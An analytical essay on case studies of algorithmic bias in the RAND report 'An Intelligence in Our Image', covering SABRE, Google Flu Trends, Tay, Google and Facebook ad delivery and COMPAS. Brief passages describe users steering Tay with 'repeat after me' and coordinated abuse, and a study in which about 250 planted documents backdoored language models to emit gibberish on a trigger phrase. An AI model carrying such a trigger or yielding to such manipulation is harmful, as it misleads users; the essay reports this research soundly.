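# Case studies of algorithmic failure in Osoba and Welser's An Intelligence in Our Image

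## The report and its shorter examples

*An Intelligence in Our Image* (2017), by Osonde Osoba and William Welser IV, is a short report on error and bias in algorithms. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in Santa Monica, California, published it in April that year. Welser led RAND's Engineering and Applied Sciences Department at the time, according to *Algorithms May Not Lie, But They Can Have Bias* (Brodie 2017), broadcast on the Arizona radio station KJZZ. The advisory board of RAND's Center for Global Risk and Security funded the report, with some support from fees that RAND earns on client work. Osoba and Welser wrote for officials and managers who choose or run automated systems, and they mention criminal justice, public works and welfare administration in particular.

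The report is 26 pages long and has one figure. Osoba and Welser's only original evidence is a small simulation of police patrols. They otherwise reviewed cases that journalists, lawyers and computer scientists had already documented, among them Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's advertisements on searches for personal names, and the COMPAS scores that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Other cases get a paragraph or a single sentence. The argument therefore depends a good deal on the accuracy of those brief summaries.

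Osoba and Welser worried about the trust people place in algorithms. People credit algorithms with an "aura of objectivity and infallibility", they write, but a procedure that treats every case the same way can still treat people unfairly. They grant that human decisions suffer from comparable biases. But when a person decides badly, it is usually clearer who is accountable.

### Correct code and correct behaviour

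Osoba and Welser use "artificial agent" to mean an algorithm or AI system that makes decisions or takes actions for people. They call such an agent a "misbehaving algorithm" when its results are incorrect, inequitable or dangerous. They stress that the phrase is only a metaphor. How people specify such a system determines what it does, so the system itself cannot be morally blamed.

Osoba and Welser's central distinction concerns what makes an algorithm valid. A program that calculates a tip, sorts a list or works out a tax bill follows a fixed procedure, and it is valid if the programmer implemented that procedure correctly. Anyone with the list can check whether a sorting program sorted all of it. A learning algorithm changes its behaviour in response to data, so both its code and the behaviour it has learned must be correct. Designers tend to focus on the code, while the public cares about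 the behaviour. Osoba and Welser give the example of Tay, whose software worked as designed but which Twitter users still taught to make offensive statements.

The idea of a "data diet" follows from this. A system that learns with little human direction is only as good as its data, and much of that data records what people did, including their prejudices. Even a flawless learning procedure will produce a system that imitates those prejudices if it is applied to such data.

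The term "disparate impact" comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose tests for job applicants looked neutral but were unrelated to the job and disadvantaged Black applicants. Osoba and Welser, following the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, apply the term to artificial agents that systematically disadvantage one group through a seemingly reasonable procedure. Deleting the sensitive variable from the data often doesn't fix this, because a learning algorithm can infer it from other variables. For example, it can estimate a person's income from a ZIP code and then in effect sort people by income.

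### SABRE

The oldest of the shorter cases is SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system, which involved no machine learning. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) give its history in *Auditing Algorithms*. American began work on it with IBM in 1951 and launched it in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were using SABRE terminals to book seats on most airlines, including American's competitors.

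Employees at American Airlines noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best one for the query. They called the exploitation of this habit "screen science". At first American favored its own flights indirectly, by choosing defensible ranking criteria, such as nonstop service or particular connecting points, on which those flights happened to do well. The method later became cruder, and travel agents and competitors saw that the first result was often an American flight that was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The Civil Aeronautics Board and the Department of Justice opened antitrust investigations. American's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny the bias, and told Congress that the preferential display, and the market share it brought, was "the competitive raison d'etre" of the reservation system. In 1984 the Board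 ordered every reservation system to disclose the criteria it used to order flights, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

Osoba and Welser, who rely mainly on a 1996 article by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, describe the bias in stronger terms. They write that SABRE "always" put American's flights on the first page, even when other airlines had cheaper or more direct ones, while Sandvig and colleagues write that American's flights were "often" the top result. (The two works also disagree on what SABRE stands for.) The difference between "always" and "often" matters little, since even a partial bias is enough to shift market share when agents habitually take the first flight offered.

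The case fits awkwardly with the report's distinction between code and learned behaviour, though. SABRE followed a fixed procedure and did what American wanted, so it was valid by the test of correct implementation. One can check a tax program against the tax code, but travel agents had no such document to check SABRE against until the Board required one. Somebody has to decide whose specification code should meet before anyone can ask whether it is correct, and the report's distinction omits this step.

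### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends failed even though nobody tried to make it fail. It used people's searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for influenza-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the same figure from surveillance reports, typically about two weeks late, and Google built the tool to produce it sooner. The case is unusually easy to judge because each estimate could soon be checked against the CDC's trusted figure.

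Osoba and Welser give Google Flu Trends one sentence, calling it "famous for repeatedly misdiagnosing nationwide flu trends". The paper they cite, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), reports that the tool's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013. In the winter of 2012–13 the tool predicted more than double the CDC's figure. That error made headlines, and the same group discussed it in *The Parable of Google Flu*.

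Part of the problem was how the tool was built. Google's engineers had searched among 50 million candidate terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by coincidence or only because they also rise in winter, and the engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball for this reason. Google blamed the 2012–13 error on news coverage, which might have led healthy but worried people to search for information about flu. Lazer and colleagues doubted this because the estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, a year before the supposed media panic. They thought it likely that the error also came from Google's frequent changes to its search engine, which changed what people searched for, and from the engineers' choice to leave the CDC's past reports out of the model.

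Google revised the tool in the autumn of 2013, damping the spikes that it attributed to news stories and changing the estimation method. The next season, the estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and their peak was still about 30% above the CDC's. That was an improvement, but the tool did not significantly outperform a simple projection from old CDC figures. When Lazer and colleagues combined its estimates with earlier CDC reports, the time of year and the tool's recent errors, the average error over thirty weeks fell from 0.211 to 0.085 percentage points. The national improvement was not statistically significant because thirty weeks were too few, but the improvement across ten regions was significant.

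"Misdiagnosing" is fair, but it leaves out the most useful part of the finding. The errors were mostly in one direction and followed a pattern, so a better model could have removed much of the error, and the searches did carry real information about the flu. Nothing in these papers suggests that the overestimates burdened one group of people more than another, so the case is purely one of inaccuracy and doesn't support the report's larger concern with inequity.

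### Potholes and photographs

The next example concerns inequity. A city, which Osoba and Welser do not name, tried to find potholes using data collected passively from residents' smartphones. Poorer residents were less likely to own smartphones. Streets with few phones would produce few reports, and a repair department that relied on the reports would send its crews elsewhere.

*An Intelligence in Our Image* describes the harm in the pothole example only conditionally, saying that the make-up of smartphone ownership "would have led to blind spots", which "would have had the effect" of depriving less affluent citizens of repairs. The report cites a 2013 *Foreign Policy* article by the researcher Kate Crawford, but it identifies no neglected street and gives no count of missed potholes. Because the example appears in the same list of algorithmic errors as Flu Trends, whose errors people had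 measured week by week, a quick reader could easily mistake this forecast of harm for a recorded failure. The reasoning behind the forecast is sound, and it shows, as the flu case could not, that data can be accurate about everybody in them and still mislead because some people are missing.

In the last of the four examples, Yahoo's image tagging, the data included the people affected, but in smaller numbers. Osoba and Welser use it to illustrate what they call sample-size disparity. Learning algorithms make statistical estimates, which get worse with fewer examples. For a simple proportion, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true proportion and *n* the number of examples. For the same *p*, the estimate for a group with 100 examples has ten times the standard error of the estimate for a group with 10,000, even if the programmer has treated both groups alike. Osoba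 and Welser expect credit scoring models, likewise, to make more mistakes about groups that have seldom borrowed.

They then state that Yahoo's automatic tagger made racist choices of label "precisely because of demographic inhomogeneity in its training data", and cite a *Wall Street Journal* article of August 2015 by Elizabeth Dwoskin. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence in the report doesn't justify "precisely because". To establish the cause, one would want the tagger's error rates for different groups, the composition of its training images and, ideally, a second tagger trained on a more even set. The report has none of these. Small samples also explain only why a system makes more errors with some faces than with others, not why those errors are insulting. That also depends on which labels the designers allowed and whether anyone had set the system to treat some mistakes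 as far worse than others.

### Audits and regulatory restraint

The four failures have different causes, and no single repair would have fixed them all. Osoba and Welser list several partial remedies: statistical corrections for unfairness, which usually reduce accuracy somewhat; a public with more "informed skepticism"; disclosure when an algorithm has shaped a decision; and more diverse teams of designers. For policymakers, however, they prefer the algorithm audit, which judges a system by its results, much as people often judge one another. They think avoiding algorithms altogether is impossible, given the volume of data. Publishing the code is of limited help, because a modern learned model can remain too complex to interpret even after someone has taken it apart.

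They take the idea from Sandvig and colleagues, who had adapted it from tests for discrimination in housing and hiring. In the classic version a researcher sends employers equivalent résumés under different names and counts the replies. For internet platforms Sandvig's group described five designs:

- reading the code, if the owner discloses it;
- asking users what they see, or collecting their results;
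- sending the platform automated queries;
- creating false accounts that imitate different kinds of user;
- recruiting real people to act as testers.

They thought the last approach was the most promising, partly for a legal reason. In 2014, they believed that using automated queries and false accounts could expose researchers to prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while hiring a human tester probably would not. By 2021, there were enough algorithm audits for a systematic review, *Problematic Machine Behavior*.

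Among the shorter cases, outsiders caught the problems with SABRE and Flu Trends by examining outputs, and the flu researchers also relied on the CDC's independent count. The pothole detector is harder to audit because a pothole that no phone reports leaves no output to examine. An auditor would have to send someone out to look at the streets.

Auditing an algorithm's outputs has a further limitation, which Osoba and Welser partly acknowledge. Such audits mainly produce statistics of the kind that the Supreme Court set aside in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). The Court upheld a death sentence despite careful statistics showing a racial disparity in Georgia's capital sentencing, reasoning that the figures did not prove bias in that one case. Osoba and Welser discuss the ruling and conclude that algorithms need tools for tracing the causes of individual decisions.

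Osoba and Welser warn that the risk will persist while artificial agents "remain unregulated", and they recommend audits partly because audits make regulation easier. But they also want the drive for remedies "tempered with a healthy dose of regulatory restraint", since any remedy would bind algorithms to social values and somebody would have to choose which ones. They don't say when an audit should become compulsory.

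*Education Week* interviewed Osoba and Welser about software for schools. Herold (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias a Rising Concern for Ed-Tech Field, RAND Researchers Say*, reported on 11 April that Welser thought it too early to regulate the field or to require tests for disparate impact in every case. Welser wanted developers and educators to agree first on when a test is due: "Is it when 300 children use your product? Or 100,000 children?" Osoba asked developers to be more open about their algorithms at the outset and to test for disparate impact afterwards. He sounded less patient by September, when Grunfeld (2017), in *The Intersection of Algorithms and an Individual's Rights*, quoted him as saying that "AI use is moving too fast" and that the people who check for bias do not have enough time.

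## Systems that learn from their users: Tay and Google's advertisements

Osoba and Welser draw on the idea of a data diet to derive what they call the "paradox of artificial agency", which is that systems that learn from human data with little human direction often end up with human biases. Their main examples are Tay and Google's advertisements on name searches. They also mention that IBM had to stop Watson, its system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, from swearing after it had taken in some unsavoury data. Google's autocomplete learned from past searches to suggest defamatory endings to queries about people and groups, and they note that Germany holds Google partly responsible for the suggestions.

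The argument depends on the claim that the data caused these systems' bad behaviour. For both main examples, the evidence is weaker than the report suggests.

### Tay

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released Tay, a chatbot for research on conversation, on Twitter on Wednesday 23 March 2016. By Friday the company was apologising for it (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). According to New America's essay *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Tay wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft had trained it on anonymised public data and material from professional comedians. The company had also prepared replies for a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after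 a police officer put him in a chokehold in 2014. The essay reports that Tay posted over 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute.

Many of the tweets were racist, sexist or antisemitic, and some harassed individuals, including the game designer Zoe Quinn. Microsoft deleted some of the worst and took Tay offline. On Thursday a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's blog post *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during a test, and it tweeted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

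Osoba and Welser first list Tay with AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, among the "commercial successes" that show how far learning systems have come, and cite Lee's apology as their source. The label is wrong, since Tay was an experiment that Microsoft withdrew within a day. A page later, they use Tay as their example of correct code that learned bad behaviour, and add that extensive testing in controlled environments had revealed no problems. Their only source is again Lee's apology, so these claims come from Microsoft's description of its own code and tests.

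It is hard to establish how much of its offensive output Tay had learned. Reporters noticed at the time that Tay would repeat a sentence if a user told it to "repeat after me". Such a tweet involves no learning, and is evidence only of what the user dictated and what the designers allowed. A chatbot can also build a reply from the current conversation and keep nothing afterwards. Tay learned from its users, in the sense relevant to the report, only if one person's messages changed what it later wrote to somebody else.

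Some tweets clearly went beyond repetition. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that "it was made up". Nobody dictated that reply. It could have come from the public data that Microsoft used before the launch or from messages that users sent that day, and we cannot tell which from the tweet alone. Tay also told one user "i love feminism now", which fits badly with its sexist posts and suggests that its replies depended a good deal on the particular exchange. New America similarly argues that Tay had no coherent ideology and only associated words with other words. eWeek describes the account as "parroting and ultimately generating" offensive conversations, which implies that Tay did both, but none of these sources gives the proportions. To find them, Microsoft would have had to count the dictated tweets and ask the bot the same neutral questions before and after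 its 16 hours online.

Whether users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets matters for the claim in *An Intelligence in Our Image* that the code was sound. If they did, the bot was doing what its designers had built it to do, and the mistake lay in the specification, as it did with SABRE. Caroline Sinders, whom New America quotes, called a bot that people can teach to be racist "a design flaw". The prepared replies show that Microsoft had expected trouble on some subjects. Its tests could still have missed the problem if the testers behaved better than the people who later attacked the bot. Microsoft had some grounds for confidence because it had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, successfully in China, though limits on speech are tighter there.

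Tay also fits the "paradox" less well than it first appears, because the paradox concerns systems that absorb ordinary prejudice from ordinary human data. By Microsoft's account, a group of users set out to make Tay offensive, so its tweets were hardly a fair sample of what people on Twitter thought. The case is much better evidence for Osoba and Welser's narrower point that a system that adapts to its input gives malicious users a way to attack it.

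A more recent failure shows that a chatbot can echo its users without being retrained. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter), posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a change to the code around the language model. The change was live for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. If that account is right, xAI had changed only the instructions sent to the model along with users' posts.

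A model with poisoned training data learns bad behaviour from documents that somebody planted before its release. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number was roughly the same for a model with 600 million parameters as for one with 13 billion, although the larger model had trained on more than twenty times as much text. Osoba and Welser's phrase "data diet" suggests that behaviour follows the overall quality of the data, but almost all of the data in this experiment was clean. But gibberish on cue is much simpler to teach than a prejudice, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could have produced a chatbot like Tay.

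### Advertisements on searches for names

Google's advertisements showed no sign of an attack. In 2012 a search for a person's name often brought up advertisements from companies that sell public records. One of them, Instant Checkmate, used some neutral texts, such as "Located:" followed by the name, and others in which the name was followed by "Arrested?". Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, had seen an arrest advertisement for her own name, although the company held no arrest record under it. Searches for three women called Jill brought up neutral texts, although the company held arrest records under all three names. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) tested whether the choice of text varied with the race that people associate with the name.

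For a systematic test, Sweeney chose 63 first names given mainly to Black or mainly to white babies, nearly all of them from earlier studies of birth records. Sweeney then found the full names of real people through web searches, for instance by combining "Ebony" with "PhD", and excluded one first name, Diamond, because it caused too much confusion. Photographs confirmed that the names were good indicators of race, with Black people in 88% of the pictures for Black-associated names and white people in 96% of those for white-associated names. In September and October 2012 Sweeney searched for all 2,184 full names on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's advertisements.

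| Site | Names | Full names searched | Instant Checkmate advertisements | Share suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | Black-associated | 835 | 488 | 60% |
| Reuters.com | White-associated | 1,349 | 638 | 48% |
| Google.com | Black-associated | 835 | 366 | 92% |
| Google.com | White-associated | 1,349 | 66 | 80% |

The difference on Reuters.com is very unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 14.32, *p* < 0.001). Sweeney also applied a test that American employment regulators use for disparate impact. It divides the worse-off group's rate of good outcomes by the other group's, and a result below 80% is a warning sign. On Reuters.com, 40% of the advertisements for Black-associated names were neutral, against 52% for white-associated names, which gives a result of 77%. On Google.com, the rates were 8% and 20%, which gives 40%. These are only comparisons, because no employer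 had made a decision subject to the law.

The percentages for single first names are less reliable. The 100% rate of arrest texts that Sweeney reports for Dustin on Google.com comes from one advertisement. But the overall percentages understate one part of the disparity, because they leave out searches where Instant Checkmate did not appear. If each search produced at most one of its advertisements, an arrest text appeared on about 35% of searches for Black-associated names on Reuters.com and 23% of those for white-associated names. On Google.com the figures were about 40% and 4%. Most of the gap on Google.com comes from how often Instant Checkmate appeared, and only a little from the wording of its advertisements.

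Osoba and Welser cite Sweeney's study as a case of targeted advertising making defamatory inferences "because of biases automatically learned from data". Sweeney asked whether Instant Checkmate, Google or society was to blame, but did not claim to know. The company could have supplied more arrest texts for Black-associated names. Osoba and Welser's account matches only the other explanation, in which the company would have supplied the same texts for everyone and left the choice to Google. Google's system gave each text an equal chance at first and then favoured whichever drew the most clicks. If searchers clicked on "Arrested?" more often beside Black-associated names, the system would have learned to show it there more often.

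Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it gave Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name. That would favour the second explanation, but nobody outside the company could check this claim, and last names can also correlate with race. Google and Instant Checkmate both denied racial profiling in statements preserved by the AI Incident Database (2013), and Google added that advertisers choose their own keywords.

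Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, revisited the question as advertisers, which gave them access to Google's performance figures. In 2019 they ran 865 campaigns for six weeks, each aimed at searches for one full name that combined one of Sweeney's first names with a common last name. Every campaign used the same advertisement for federal government jobs. At the end, Google still considered 22% of the campaigns for Black-associated names eligible to run, compared with 11% of those for white-associated names.

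The number of searches explained the difference, rather than users' clicks, since the click rates were 0.53% and 0.56%. People searched less often for the Black-associated names, so Google had less data to judge the advertisement with. It had calculated a quality score for 95% of the campaigns for white-associated names and 74% of those for Black-associated names. Whenever it calculated a score, the score was low and the advertisement mostly stopped appearing. Once Lambrecht and Tucker accounted for search volume, the racial difference was no longer statistically significant. They illustrate the effect with a system that needs 100 views to reject a bad advertisement. Those views would reach a third of a group of 300 people, but only about 3% of a group of 3,000.

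This is the sample-size problem that Osoba and Welser describe in discussing Yahoo's image tagger, and it can arise even when users are not prejudiced. It might help explain why Instant Checkmate's ads appeared much more often beside Black-associated names on Google.com. It is less useful for explaining the ads' wording, because Lambrecht and Tucker used a single text, and people may respond quite differently to an offer of government jobs than to the word "Arrested?". The cause of the 2012 pattern remains unknown.

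### Who sees an advertisement

Sweeney studied the advertisements that appear beside a name, regardless of who searches for it. Facebook also decides which users see an advertisement, and experimenters there could separate the causes more cleanly. Lambrecht and Tucker's *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018) had already found that fewer women than men saw an advertisement for careers in science and technology. Advertisements cost more to show to young women because many advertisers want to reach them, so a system that minimises cost will show such an advertisement mostly to men.

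Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this by running the same advertisement with the same target audience on daily budgets from $1 to $50. The people who saw it were over 55% male on the lowest budgets and under 45% male on the highest. They then kept the budget fixed and varied the content. An advertisement about bodybuilding reached an audience over 75% male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience over 90% female. Neither was targeted by gender, and most of the difference came from the picture.

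The skew in the audience for the bodybuilding advertisements was there from the start, which suggests that Facebook did not learn it from men's clicks on the first ones. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked. The researchers also made pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square while the image file still held all the original information. Among all US users, the audience was still about 60% male for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% male for the "female" ones. Viewers could not see the difference, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the pictures automatically and predicting who would find them relevant.

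Job advertisements showed the same pattern. With identical targeting, advertisements for lumber work reached an audience up to 90% male and 72% white. The audience was up to 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and up to 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Ali and colleagues caution that these figures describe their own advertisements and cannot be generalized to all job advertisements.

The report's explanation is reasonable for Facebook. Facebook uses records of past behaviour to predict who will engage with an advertisement, and its classifier may well have learned stereotypes from those records, although the experimenters could not inspect its training data. But the budget experiment shows that the prices other advertisers are willing to pay can also produce an unequal audience, even when the platform has learned no association between an advertisement and a group.

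### Correcting the delivery

The US Department of Justice sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over its delivery of housing advertisements, and they settled in 2022. Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains how it works. For housing, job and credit advertisements, Meta compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it. If the share of men is too high, the system adjusts the bids to slow delivery to men or speed it up to women. The bidding does not explicitly use an individual's gender or race, but if the system succeeds, the result is much the same as if it did.

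This deals with unequal delivery whatever the cause, and it is close to what Osoba and Welser had in mind when they recommended judging algorithms by their results. But much depends on which result the parties measure. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system on real advertisements and found that it reduced the disparities but raised the price of reaching each person, so the same budget informed fewer people about housing. The settlement counts how many times an advertisement appears, not how many different people see it, and Meta can comply by reducing access for the better-served group. The researchers' alternative reached more people in every group at a lower cost to advertisers, which suggests that the extra expense is avoidable.

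The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta discriminates by sex in showing job advertisements, according to Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the women's rights organisation that pursued the case. Bannor described the ruling in Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish-language interview of 16 October 2026, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. The campaign group Global Witness had earlier taken real vacancies from the jobs site Indeed and paid to run them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording. It found that Facebook still showed them selectively to men or to women.

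## COMPAS and the ProPublica analysis

COMPAS is the most serious case in *An Intelligence in Our Image*, because courts can use its scores to help decide whether someone waits for trial at home or in jail. Osoba and Welser took their evidence from a 2016 investigation of the scores by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom.

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, which developed it, calculates the scores from a survey. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, notes that the survey has more than 130 questions and draws partly on official records. The survey has no question about race.

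Defendants awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, received at least three scores, which rated their risk of committing any new offence, committing a violent offence and failing to appear in court. Each score runs from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

### The Broward County data

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the analysis was designed. The reporters chose Broward County because it is large and uses COMPAS in decisions about pretrial release, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them scores for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people. They then matched those people by name and date of birth to criminal records up to 1 April 2016. They checked 400 random cases and found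 errors in 3.75% of them.

ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, but ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. It treated scores of 5 and above as higher risk because, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. It did not examine the COMPAS score for failing to appear in court.

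| Score | Defendants | Number | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | Black | 3,696 | 51.4% | 44.8% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| Any offence | White | 2,454 | 39.4% | 23.5% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| Violent offence | Black | 3,178 | 13.9% | 38.1% | 38.4% | 20.7% |
| Violent offence | White | 2,265 | 9.1% | 18.5% | 62.6% | 16.8% |

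The first two rows show the best-known result. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black people and 23% of white people had a higher-risk score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black people and 48% of white people had a low score. COMPAS erred about equally often for both groups, but its errors tended to overstate the risk for Black defendants and understate it for white defendants.

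### What Osoba and Welser reported

Osoba and Welser write that ProPublica found "extreme systematic bias", though the word "extreme" does not appear in ProPublica's account of its method. They first mention the anecdotes in *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that presented the investigation to the public. The article opens with Brisha Borden, who had tried to ride off on an unlocked child's bicycle, and pictures Bernard Parker, whom COMPAS rated high risk, beside Dylan Fugett, whom it rated low. Osoba and Welser sensibly treat such comparisons only as hints and turn to the statistics for support.

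Osoba and Welser give statistics only in one quoted sentence about the violent-crime score. According to that sentence, Black defendants were twice as likely to be wrongly labelled higher risk, and the label missed white recidivists 63.2% more often. Both ratios are correct, but the report omits the rates behind them, as well as the better-known figures of 45% and 23%. A reader therefore can't tell that the violent-crime score was wrong about most of the people it flagged as higher risk. Only about 20% of them had a new arrest for a violent crime, compared with 11% of defendants in general. The score therefore carried some information, but the low figure is arguably as worrying as the racial gap.

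Osoba and Welser also describe COMPAS as software for "sentencing and parole hearings across the country" and call the people it scored "convicts". Courts elsewhere did use it at sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a COMPAS score as long as it did not determine the sentence. But the Broward defendants were awaiting trial, and ProPublica had removed the parole scores. People before a parole board have different records and different base rates, so the error rates for them could be quite different.

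### How much the base rates explain

A gap in false positive rates can arise even if a score works equally well for both groups, because the rate depends on how common rearrest is. Let *p* be a group's base rate. The score catches a share 1 − FNR of the people who go on to be rearrested, where FNR is the false negative rate, so correctly flagged people make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people flagged wrongly, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the wrongly flagged by everyone with no new arrest, who make up 1 − *p* of the group, gives the false positive rate (FPR). This is the identity in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

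FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the violent-crime score the factors are as follows.

| Factor | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*/(1 − *p*) | 0.162 | 0.100 | 1.62 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 3.82 | 4.94 | 0.77 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.616 | 0.374 | 1.65 |
| False positive rate | 0.381 | 0.185 | 2.07 |

The difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.62 times the rate for white defendants, but the observed ratio was 2.07. The higher-risk label was right slightly more often for Black defendants, which narrowed the gap. However, the score labeled 62% of the Black defendants who were later arrested for violence as higher risk, compared with only 37% of the white ones, which widened it.

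Most of the doubling that Osoba and Welser quote would therefore have appeared even if the score had been equally reliable for both groups in those two respects. The rest does not prove bias either, because a higher-risk group can have more people above the cut-off even when each score means the same thing for everyone. If Northpointe had closed the gap by holding both groups to the white defendants' predictive value and false positive rate, the score could have flagged only 23% of the Black defendants who were later arrested for violence.

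### Northpointe's reply and ProPublica's answer

Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias in a 37-page reply in July 2016. The company, later renamed equivant, restates this position in *Response to ProPublica*. Its main argument was predictive parity. A judge who sees a score doesn't know whether the defendant will be rearrested, and needs the score to mean the same thing for everybody. COMPAS did reasonably well by this standard, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with higher-risk scores were arrested again. In a passage that ProPublica quotes, Northpointe wrote that the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

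ProPublica replied that the system looks different to a defendant. Someone who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labeled high risk, which was almost twice as high for Black people. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the same system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. This is a good argument for caring about error rates, and Northpointe's dismissal of them is hard to defend when a wrong label can deprive a person of their liberty.

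ProPublica's statistical arguments are weaker. It noted that COMPAS put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk group, though only 51% were rearrested, and 35% of white defendants, though 39% were. A made-up example shows that this mismatch can occur without COMPAS exaggerating Black defendants' risk. Suppose that anyone labeled higher-risk has a 60% chance of rearrest, and anyone labeled low-risk a 30% chance. If 700 of 1,000 Black defendants and 300 of 1,000 white defendants are labeled higher-risk, 510 Black and 390 white defendants will be rearrested in total, the same rates as in the real data. Again, more Black defendants are labeled higher-risk than are rearrested, while the reverse is true of white defendants. The false positive rates are 57% for Black defendants and 20% for white defendants, a wider gap than the real one, even though the label means the same for both groups.

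ProPublica also used a regression to compare defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same outcome after two years. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score for general recidivism and 77% more likely to get one for violent recidivism. Differences in those factors therefore don't explain the gap, but people with the same outcome may have had different risks beforehand, and the regression left out most of the COMPAS questions. Some of those answers may have predicted rearrest and also differed by race. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were rearrested at higher rates in every risk category, which one would not expect if COMPAS had inflated their scores relative to arrests, though arrests are themselves a skewed measure of crime.

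One claim in ProPublica's point-by-point response contradicts its own data. ProPublica concluded that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, because the likelihood ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. This ratio measures how much a higher-risk label raises the odds of rearrest above the group's starting odds. In ProPublica's table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. The label raised the odds by a larger factor for white defendants, but their starting odds were lower.

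ProPublica's case was stronger on the choice of cut-off. Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as higher risk had inflated the false positives. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, and the ratio between them rose to about three. Chouldechova also found a substantial gap at the stricter cut-off. She added that this cut-off suits courts poorly if they think it worse to release a dangerous person than to flag a harmless one. She cited estimates that the first error is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as the second.

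### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova's identity also shows that no ordinary score can meet both Northpointe's and ProPublica's criteria when base rates differ. If two groups have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate, then *p*/(1 − *p*), the only other term in the equation, must also be the same for both. Groups with different base rates must therefore differ on at least one of the three measures, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly.

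Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about the scores themselves, without a cut-off. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the two groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect: a given score means the same probability of rearrest in both groups, people who are not rearrested have the same average score in both groups, and people who are rearrested do too. They posted their paper in September 2016 and Chouldechova posted hers in October, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, published on 30 December.

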